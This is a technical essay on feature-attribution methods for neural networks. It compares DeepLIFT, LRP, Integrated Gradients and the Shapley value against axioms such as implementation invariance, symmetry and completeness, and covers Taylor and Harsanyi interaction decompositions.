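DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. For each, it measures the amount added on its own and the amount added after the other, then averages the two amounts. In both $f$ and $g$, the positive part of the output neuron's sum adds 2 on its own and 1 after the negative part, so $x_1$ gets 1.5. The negative part adds 0 on its own and $-1$ after the positive part, so $x_2$ gets $-0.5$. RevealCancel therefore removes the disagreement in this example and matches the Shapley value. It is still not invariant in general, because it works neuron by neuron.

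Popular software often lacks RevealCancel. Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for PyTorch, supports only the Rescale rule. DeepSHAP and DeepExplain also support only this rule, according to the documentation for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original developers' software.

DeepLIFT's violation of implementation invariance may often be small. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, especially on simple models, and Kundaje Lab reports the same experience. Integrated Gradients gives equivalent networks the same attributions, so if DeepLIFT is close to it on two such networks, DeepLIFT's attributions for the two must be close to each other. This is less reassuring for networks that multiply neurons together, where Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods diverge.

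### LRP with and without the bias

The result for LRP depends on how the rule treats the bias. Suppose first that the denominator leaves it out. The output neuron of $f$ has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 3 and $-1$, which sum to 2. The hidden neurons therefore get $\tfrac{3}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Each has only one input, which receives all of its relevance, so the attributions are $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$ the contributions are 2 and $-1$, which sum to 1, and the attributions are $(2, -1)$. This version conserves relevance but is not invariant. It agrees with DeepLIFT here because every neuron in both networks has an activation of 0 at the baseline, so the changes that DeepLIFT uses equal the activations.

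Now include the bias in the denominator. In $f$, the output neuron's sum is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, so the hidden neurons get 3 and $-1$ and pass these on to the features. In $g$, the output neuron has no bias, and the hidden neurons get 2 and $-1$. The first hidden neuron has a contribution of 3 from $x_1$ and a bias of $-1$, which sum to 2, so $x_1$ receives

$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{2} = 3.$$

Both networks get $(3, -1)$. The attributions sum to 2 although the output is 1, because in each network the bias absorbs a relevance of $-1$.

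Gradient × input gives the same result. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why: LRP with the bias included reduces to gradient × input on such networks. This form of LRP therefore satisfies implementation invariance but fails completeness, as gradient × input does. So only some LRP rules violate implementation invariance.

| Method | Attributions on $f$ | Attributions on $g$ | Sum |
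|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | 1 |
| Shapley value | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | 1 |
| LRP, bias left out | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ | 1 |
| LRP, bias included | $(3, -1)$ | $(3, -1)$ | 2 |
| Gradient × input | $(3, -1)$ | $(3, -1)$ | 2 |

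### Should attributions ignore the implementation?

Sundararajan and colleagues base the axiom on the meaning of attribution, which is to assign credit or blame for the output to the input features. This definition involves inputs and outputs but not the network's internal workings. If credit depends only on how the output varies with the inputs, then two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, as the axiom requires.

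The argument depends mainly on the "if", because a definition that does not mention the internals does not forbid a method from using them. Sundararajan and colleagues add a second argument, based on training. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so different parameter values can produce the same function, and chance events such as the random starting weights may decide which values training reaches. They argue that attributions should not depend on such accidents. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also warns that attributions could otherwise encode unimportant aspects of the model's structure. It applies the axiom to interactions between features too, and criticises an earlier method for inspecting only a network's first layer, which can differ greatly between equivalent networks.

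The networks $f$ and $g$ are a good example for the argument about training because they share an architecture and differ only in two biases. If a developer retrained a model and got $g$ instead of $f$, DeepLIFT's attribution to $x_1$ would rise from 1.5 to 2, and the developer might conclude that the new model relies more on $x_1$, although no prediction has changed. Many other parameter changes that preserve the function leave DeepLIFT's and LRP's attributions unchanged. Examples are swapping two hidden neurons, and doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights.

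The main objection to this axiom is that some people want to know about the implementation. Someone who asks how $g$ reaches its answer might prefer $(2, -1)$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$, because $g$'s output neuron adds 2 and $-1$. In $f$ the first amount is 3, and the bias is subtracted afterwards. An engineer who plans to remove neurons needs to know about that difference, but an attribution that satisfies the axiom cannot reflect it. *Interpretability*, an essay on Integrated Gradients, remarks that people disagree about which axioms are common sense, and they may well disagree about this one.

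Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their work does not address the logic a network uses. According to their 2016 paper, they considered examining a network the way one would examine code written by a person, but judged that this would be hard and probed it with altered inputs instead. This practical reason explains why they studied the function a network computes, but it is not an argument against methods that study the network's parts.

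Supporters of LRP see its dependence on a network's individual operations as a strength. *AttnLRP* (2024) argues that the freedom to design a propagation rule for each kind of operation allows more faithful explanations. It also criticises gradient × input for noisy gradients and low faithfulness. Gradient × input is implementation invariant, but this criticism does not show that invariance causes these problems, because a method can be invariant without relying on the gradient at a single point.

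A method that violates implementation invariance depends on a network's internal parts, but this is only weak evidence that it accurately describes how the network works. *When Explanations Lie* found that many methods that modify backpropagation, including forms of LRP, are largely insensitive to the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified method it tested that did not have this problem.

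One can also study a network's parts without giving up the axiom by treating hidden neurons as the features. *Interpretability* notes that researchers now use Integrated Gradients in this way. In $f$, the hidden activations go from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, and the rest of the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - 1)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the hidden neurons $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the activations go from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the rest of the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, and the attributions are $(2, -1)$. The attributions differ without breaking any axiom because the two networks compute different functions from hidden layer to output. This seems a better answer to the engineer than a method that mixes the two questions, since it uses attributions to the inputs to describe the function and attributions to the hidden neurons to describe the implementation.

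### Equality on every input

Functional equivalence requires equal outputs on every input, including inputs that never occur. This matters for DNA models, which typically represent each position in a sequence by four numbers, a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Take a simplified alphabet of two letters, so that $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ for every real input, and compare

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \quad \text{and} \quad G(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_2.$$

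$F$ and $G$ agree on every input that encodes a DNA sequence but differ at $(1, 1)$, so the axiom does not apply to them. At $(1, 0)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$ for $F$ and $(0, 0)$ for $G$, so the letter that is present gets all the credit in one model and none in the other.

For features whose sum is fixed, Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting the average weight from each weight and adjusting the bias so that the output on real inputs stays the same. In the example, both models become $0.5 + 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. They are then equal everywhere, so Integrated Gradients assigns $(0.5, 0)$ to both.

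The axiom also does not cover networks that compute almost the same function, as two separately trained networks may. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient by as much as 1.

### Shifting the inputs

Implementation invariance is easy to confuse with input invariance, which concerns a change in how the data are recorded. Suppose a developer adds a constant $c$ to every feature and corrects the first layer's biases so that the predictions stay the same. The new model is $\tilde f(u) = f(u - c)$, where $u = x + c$. Input invariance requires the attributions to stay the same too.

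Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues tested this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first received the original pixel values and the second received shifted ones, with its biases corrected so that both networks produced the same outputs. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), plain gradients passed, as did methods that estimate which part of the input carries the signal, but some attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, failed.

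The result for Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. For the network $f$, adding 2 to both features changes the input from $(3, 1)$ to $(5, 3)$. The gradient is still $(1, -1)$, but gradient × input changes from $(3, -1)$ to $(5, -3)$. If the baseline moves with the data, from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, Integrated Gradients still gives $(1.5, -0.5)$. If the baseline stays at $(0, 0)$, it represents $(-2, -2)$ on the old scale, and the attributions become $(2, -1)$.

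Kindermans and colleagues found the same dependence in their experiment. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because black remains black after the shift, and failed with a baseline of zeros. The failure shows that zero has no fixed meaning, so developers should choose a baseline for what it represents in the data. Affine scale invariance, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists among the axioms, avoids the problem by moving the baseline together with the input.

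Neither kind of invariance implies the other. The networks $f$ and $\tilde f$ compute different functions, since $f(3, 1) = 1$ but $\tilde f(3, 1) = f(1, -1) = 0$, so implementation invariance does not require them to get the same attributions. Gradient × input satisfies implementation invariance but fails under the shift. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule passes under the shift if the baseline moves with the data, because it uses only changes from the baseline, which the shift does not change. But it violates implementation invariance, since it gives $f$ and $g$ different attributions.

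## Dummy, linearity and symmetry, and the methods they single out

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, and implementation invariance limits what they may depend on, but neither determines how to divide the total among the features. Dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance determine much of that division, though they rule out fewer methods than was claimed in the first uniqueness theorems.

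### Dummy and linearity

The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature that the function does not depend on. Suppose an auditor checks whether a loan model uses the applicant's sex. If it does not, a non-zero attribution to sex would wrongly indicate that it does.

Sundararajan and Najmi produced false alarms of this kind with a version of the Shapley value based on conditional expectations. This version handles missing features by averaging the prediction over the training examples that match the input on the remaining features. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the other seven still got non-zero attributions.

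Such attributions can carry information, so the axiom is open to doubt. Suppose a loan model uses only the applicant's postcode, and postcode is correlated with ethnicity. Learning the applicant's ethnicity then changes the output one expects from the model, although the model never uses it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker axiom for methods that use the data distribution: a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the distribution depends on it. This weaker axiom suits an auditor who is worried about proxies, while the original suits one who wants to know which features the model uses.

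Linearity requires that, for any models $f$ and $g$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$A(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha A(f) + \beta A(g).$$

A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution forces a linear form on the model anyway, so it should at least preserve the model's existing linear structure.

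However, linearity also excludes some reasonable ways of dividing a total. One is to divide the output in proportion to the occlusion attributions, which makes the results complete. In the earlier example of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, occlusion gives 9 and 8 for an output of 11, so the features would get about 5.82 and 5.18. Applying the same rule to each of the three terms separately gives $(3, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$, which add up to $(6, 5)$. The rule therefore violates linearity, but it is hard to say what is wrong with attributions of 5.82 and 5.18.

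### Symmetry and affine scale invariance

Two features are symmetric in a function if swapping their values never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires symmetric features to receive equal attributions when they have the same input value and the same baseline value. In the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, each feature should get $1/3$. Sundararajan and Najmi show that DeepSHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, can violate the axiom on this function. If the network first computes $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, DeepSHAP gives $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$.

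Symmetry is less convincing when one feature's value is rarer than the other's. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Suppose $x_1 = 2$ for 10 per cent of people and $x_2 = 2$ for 90 per cent. A person with both values at 2 gets a prediction of 4, against an average of 3. Conditional expectations attribute 0.9 of the difference to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, but it is a sensible explanation of why the prediction is above average. A method with the average person as its baseline could give the same answer without breaking the axiom, because the two features have different baseline values, 1.1 and 1.9.

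The motivation for affine scale invariance is that a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius, should not affect its attribution. Let $T$ replace one feature $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, and adjust the model to undo the change. The axiom then requires

$$A(x, b, f) = A\bigl(T(x), T(b), f \circ T^{-1}\bigr).$$

The argument from units supports a stronger requirement than the axiom imposes. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base from the area of the base, 9, and the height, 2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 9 to each feature. If the data record the side of the base, 3, instead of its area, the model becomes $s^2 h$, and Integrated Gradients gives 12 to the side and 6 to the height. The Shapley value gives 9 to each feature in both cases. If recording conventions shouldn't matter, it is unclear why attributions should be unaffected only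 by affine changes.

### The Shapley uniqueness theorem

Shapley's theorem applies when each feature is either present or absent, so the only data are the outputs $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of present features. It states that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states the axioms in terms of $v$, where a dummy is a feature that never changes $v$ when it joins a set, and symmetric features always change $v$ by the same amount.

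A small example shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. Let $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$. This is the sum of three simpler functions, which equal 1 when feature 1 is present, when feature 2 is present, and when both are present, respectively, and 0 otherwise. For each of the first two functions, dummy gives 0 to the feature that has no effect, and completeness gives 1 to the other. For the third, symmetry and completeness give each feature 0.5. Linearity adds these results to give 1.5 each. Any $v$ can be broken down in this way, and the breakdown is unique.

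H. Peyton Young proved another version in 1985, with strong monotonicity in place of dummy and linearity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set under one $v$ as under another, its attribution under the first is at least as large. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, claimed that symmetry was then redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, refutes this with a method that satisfies Lundberg and Lee's other axioms but not symmetry. The method removes the features in a fixed order and records each drop in the output. In the example above, removing feature 1 first gives $(2, 1)$. Sundararajan and Najmi had already made the same objection, using a product of three features.

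Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features are continuous and the theorem's four axioms are stated for $f$ instead of $v$, infinitely many methods satisfy them, because a method can then also use outputs at values between the baseline and the input.

### Path methods and the 2017 claims

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* proves that, under dummy and linearity, the attribution to a feature can depend only on the input, the baseline and the function's slope with respect to that feature. If $f$ and $g$ have the same slope with respect to $x_i$ everywhere, then $f - g$ does not depend on $x_i$. Dummy requires $x_i$ to get zero attribution for $f - g$, so linearity requires it to get the same attribution for $f$ and $g$.

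Path methods use these slopes in a natural way. Choose a path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and ends at the input when $t = 1$. The choice may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on $f$. The attributions are

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. The Shapley value averages $n!$ path methods, one for each order of switching the features individually.

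*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows how the choice of path changes the attributions for the product $x_1 x_2$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The attribution to $x_1$ is the area of the unit square below the path, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives $1/2$ to each. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ has no area below it, so it gives $0$ to $x_1$ and $1$ to $x_2$.

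In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms.

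### The symmetry proof and its gap

The symmetry proof assumes that a monotone path leaves the diagonal and constructs a function that exposes it. Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ both go from 0 to 1. The path leaves the line $x_i = x_j$ where both features equal $p$, returns to it where both equal $q$, and has $x_i > x_j$ in between. Let $f$ equal $x_i x_j$ when this product lies between $p^2$ and $q^2$, and let it stay constant at $p^2$ below that range and at $q^2$ above it. The function is symmetric, and only the detour contributes to the attributions. During the detour, the slope with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so

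$$A_i = \int x_j\,dx_i \;<\; \int x_i\,dx_i = \frac{q^2 - p^2}{2} = \int x_j\,dx_j \;<\; \int x_i\,dx_j = A_j .$$

Such a detour gives unequal attributions to symmetric features with equal values, so a path method that satisfies symmetry can't take it. This is Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version of the proof. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the 2017 version used a function whose definition is inconsistent for some inputs.

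A larger problem is that the argument works only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Otherwise the symmetry axiom requires nothing, and the path may bend. One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexamples is the path

$$\gamma_i(t) = b_i + (x_i - b_i)\,t^{(x_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Features with equal baseline and input values stay equal along this path, so it satisfies symmetry. But for $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 0.5)$ with a zero baseline, it attributes $0.4$ to $x_1$ and $0.1$ to $x_2$, while Integrated Gradients attributes $0.25$ to each.

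Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial, and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) offers one, choosing the path adaptively to reduce noise in the attributions, and proves that the result still satisfies symmetry. But because the path depends on the model, the method isn't a path method in the strict sense and isn't guaranteed to satisfy linearity.

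Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance lets us rescale every feature that changes so that it goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then forces the path for these features onto the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input. They also tried strengthening the symmetry axiom instead, but other paths still satisfied the stronger version.

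### What Friedman's theorem assumes

The claim that only path methods satisfy the other four axioms is also false. In Friedman's theorem, the function is the cost of meeting the participants' demands. The theorem assumes that this cost is zero when nobody demands anything, never falls when a demand rises, and has continuous derivatives. It also assumes that nobody's share of it is negative. Under these conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

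A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that this lets in methods that Friedman's assumptions exclude. Take $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$, and follow the path

$$(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

The output does not change on the first leg, rises by 1 on the second as $x_1$ moves, and falls by 1 on the third as $x_2$ moves back. The attributions are therefore $(1, -1)$. This path method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. But no average of monotone path methods can give a negative attribution here, because the output never falls when either feature rises. The attributions also explain the output poorly, since $x_2$ has the same value in the input as in the baseline.

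The missing condition is non-decreasing positivity, which requires attributions to be non-negative when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are again the averages of monotone path methods. For a network with continuous derivatives, the proof adds to it a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. The sum's attributions are then non-negative by non-decreasing positivity, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity the linear function's attributions can be subtracted again. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the attributions exist and almost none of the paths run along a corner.

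*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* leaves open whether, without non-decreasing positivity, every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, monotone or not.

### Four characterizations of Integrated Gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

| Distinctive condition | Other conditions | Models covered |
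|---|---|---|
| A single monotone path with symmetry | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Smooth networks, and ReLU networks with an adjusted definition |
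| A fixed division of products of powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth networks only |

"Smooth" here means analytic, so near every point the function equals its Taylor series. Models are covered only for inputs and baselines where Integrated Gradients exists.

The single-path condition excludes the Shapley value by definition. The main justification for the condition is that using one path takes less computation than averaging over several. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the pixels of a 100 by 100 image have 10,000! possible orders. Sampling a few of these orders is possible, but each takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, far more than Integrated Gradients usually needs.

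Proportionality comes from cost sharing. If several people invest in a project and the return depends only on the total invested, each should be paid in proportion to their investment. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The output is 216, which Integrated Gradients divides into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

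*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls proportionality desirable in computer vision, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Their doubt seems justified, because an image classifier that depended only on total pixel brightness would be useless. The axiom matters mainly for what it implies about other functions when combined with linearity.

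Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change, $A_i / (x_i - b_i)$. If the slope of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is at most the slope of $g$ with respect to $x_j$ everywhere between the baseline and the input, then the attribution per unit to $x_i$ in $f$ must be at most that to $x_j$ in $g$. Features that do not change get zero attribution. In the cube example, the slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere, so their attributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, giving 36 for both, but the Shapley value does not, giving 34 and 46.

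The remaining characterization requires the method to divide each product of powers, such as $x_1^2 x_2$, in proportion to the exponents. It also requires the attributions for successive Taylor approximations to approach those for the function itself.

This last result does not cover ReLU networks, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect it to them by replacing each ReLU with the softplus $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. The Integrated Gradients attributions for the softplus network then approach those for the ReLU network, for almost every input and baseline whose connecting line does not run along a corner.

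### The minimum of two features

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give very different attributions, as they do for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line from baseline to input, the features are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one. The slope is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$. For the Shapley value, switching on either feature first leaves the minimum at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature $1/2$.

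(Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and $-1.5$ for the minimum at $(5, 1)$, but by their own definition both values are $1/2$.)

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Symmetry doesn't distinguish them because the two features have different values in the input. Sundararajan and Najmi identify proportionality as the assumption that singles out Integrated Gradients, and demand monotonicity as the one that singles out the Shapley value. Their statements omit completeness, which is necessary because a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy all the other axioms. Their proof also borrowed too directly from cost sharing, and non-decreasing positivity fixes that step.

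Proportionality leads to $(1, 0)$ in a few lines. Write the minimum as

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x_1 - x_2| .$$

For $x_1 + x_2$, the attributions are $(1, 3)$. Affine scale invariance allows one to replace $x_2$ with $-x_2$, which makes $|x_1 - x_2|$ a function of the sum of 1 and $-3$. Its attributions must be proportional to these values and add up to 2, so they are $(-1, 3)$. By linearity, the minimum gets

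$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 3) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 3) = (1, 0).$$

Demand monotonicity rules this answer out. At the input $(1, 1)$, symmetry and completeness give each feature $1/2$. The minimum never falls when $x_2$ rises, so raising $x_2$ from 1 to 3 must not lower its attribution below $1/2$, but Integrated Gradients gives it 0. The violation also shows up as a jump in the attribution of $x_1$. With $x_2$ at 3, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 2.9 when $x_1 = 2.9$, but 0 when $x_1 = 3.1$, because $x_2$ is then the smaller feature all along the line. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 1.45 to 1.5 without a jump.

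The two methods also use different information about the model. The Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs when each feature is set to either its baseline value or its input value. At $(1, 3)$, the function $x_1 x_2 / 3$ has the same four outputs as the minimum, so its Shapley values are the same. Integrated Gradients uses the values in between, so it gives the two functions different attributions, with $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the product.

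Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers for the minimum somewhat subjective, but it is less so when one knows what the features are. If a feature records whether a customer has a mortgage, half a mortgage means nothing, and the Shapley value avoids evaluating the model on that input. For a photograph with a black baseline, the straight line passes through dimmer versions of the same picture, whereas the Shapley value needs pictures with some pixels blacked out, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

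## Splitting a model's output into independent and interaction effects

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on any model that is a sum of one-feature functions. They can differ only when features act jointly, as in the minimum of two features. Separating each feature's own effect from the joint effects therefore helps when comparing attribution methods. Deng and colleagues do this with a Taylor expansion in several variables.

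### Taylor terms and degree vectors

The expansion starts from the output at the baseline and adds one term for each combination of exponents. A degree vector $\kappa = (\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n)$ lists the exponents, so $\kappa_i$ is the number of times that feature $i$ appears in the term. The term is

$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1! \cdots \kappa_n!} \cdot \frac{\partial^{\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_n} f}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1} \cdots \partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}(b) \cdot (x_1 - b_1)^{\kappa_1} \cdots (x_n - b_n)^{\kappa_n}.$$

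Each term in the model's Taylor expansion is the product of a fixed coefficient, a derivative of the model at the baseline, and powers of the feature changes. The order of the term is the sum of the exponents on those changes.

With a zero baseline, the Taylor expansion of $f = 4x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1^2 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$ has three nonzero terms. For the degree vector $(2, 1)$, the coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the derivative is 2, and the product of changes is $3^2 \times 2 = 18$, so the term equals $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 18 = 18$. The terms for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 12 and 6. The three terms add up to the output of 36.

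### Grouping the terms by feature

Each term involves the features whose exponents are positive. The independent effect of feature $i$, written $\psi(i)$, is the sum of all terms that involve only feature $i$. The interaction effect $J(S)$ of a set $S$ of two or more features is the sum of all terms that involve every feature in $S$ and no others. Since each term belongs to exactly one group,

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_{i} \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| \ge 2} J(S),$$

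provided that the infinite expansion converges to $f(x)$. In the example, the first feature has an independent effect of 12, the second has none, and the pair has an interaction effect of $6 + 18 = 24$.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the split with a model that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

$$f = 3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book},$$

where each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three objects are present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. The desk and the lamp have no independent effects, because neither raises the score unless the other two objects are there.

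### The Harsanyi dividend

The same effects can be found without derivatives. To mask a feature is to set it to its baseline value, and $v(T)$ is again the output when the features in $T$ keep their input values and all others are masked. The Harsanyi dividend of a set $S$, which John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963, is the alternating sum

$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

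For two features, the interaction effect is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$, the change the two produce together minus the sum of the changes each produces alone.

Deng and colleagues prove that $H(S) = J(S)$. The key step is that masking feature $i$ makes $x_i - b_i$ zero, which removes every Taylor term containing that feature and leaves the other terms as they were. The output with only the features in $T$ unmasked is therefore

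$$v(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} J(R),$$

where, to shorten the formula, $J(\varnothing)$ stands for $f(b)$ and $J(\{i\})$ for $\psi(i)$.

We can now substitute this into the alternating sum. A given $J(R)$ appears once for each set $T$ that lies between $R$ and $S$, with sign $(-1)^{|S| - |T|}$. If $S$ has $m$ features that are not in $R$, these signs add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k} (-1)^{m-k} = (1 - 1)^m,$$

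which is zero unless $m = 0$. Only $J(S)$ survives. The same argument for a single feature gives $\psi(i) = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, so the independent effect is the change in output when feature $i$ alone moves from baseline to input.

For the study room, the score is 5 with all three objects, 3 with the book and one other object, 0 with only the desk and the lamp, 3 with the book alone, and 0 in the remaining cases. The dividend of the full set is

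$$5 - (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) - 0 = 2,$$

as it should be. For the book and the desk it is $3 - 3 - 0 + 0 = 0$, so that pair has no interaction of its own.

Deng and colleagues describe an interaction as an "AND" pattern, which contributes only when all its features are present. The study room fits this description, but the dividends can also describe features that can substitute for each other. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, each feature has an independent effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction effect of $-1$. The negative effect corrects for counting the same output twice and doesn't show that the two features work against each other.

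### Two levels of detail

Dividends contain less information than degree vectors. The function $4x_1 + 4x_1 x_2$ has the same masked outputs at $(3, 2)$ as the earlier example, namely 0, 12, 0 and 36, so masking cannot distinguish the two functions at this input. Both have an interaction effect of 24. Here it comes from a single term with degree vector $(1, 1)$, whereas in the earlier example three quarters of it came from the term with degree vector $(2, 1)$. This difference matters for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which divide each product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents.

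By contrast, dividends exist for any function, smooth or not. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) builds a theory on this by letting the input vary, so that each dividend becomes a function of the features in its set, called a synergy function. For $a + b x_1^2 + c \sin x_2 + d x_1 x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, the synergy functions are the four terms. A Taylor expansion splits $c \sin x_2$ further, into infinitely many terms with degree vectors $(0, 1)$, $(0, 3)$, $(0, 5)$ and so on, all of which belong to the independent effect of $x_2$.

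Their main theorem is that synergy functions are the only way of assigning an effect to every set of features that meets four conditions:

- The effects of all non-empty sets add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.
- A set has no effect if it contains a feature on which the function does not depend.
- Adding a function in which a set has no effect does not change that set's effect.
- A set has no effect if the output stays constant however its features vary while all the others are at the baseline.

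The last condition rules out more alternatives to the dividends than the other conditions do, because it treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that such methods may explain those models poorly.

### ReLU networks have no useful expansion

A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is linear in a small region around almost any baseline. Its second and higher derivatives are zero there, so its Taylor expansion has no interaction terms, however strongly the features interact outside that region.

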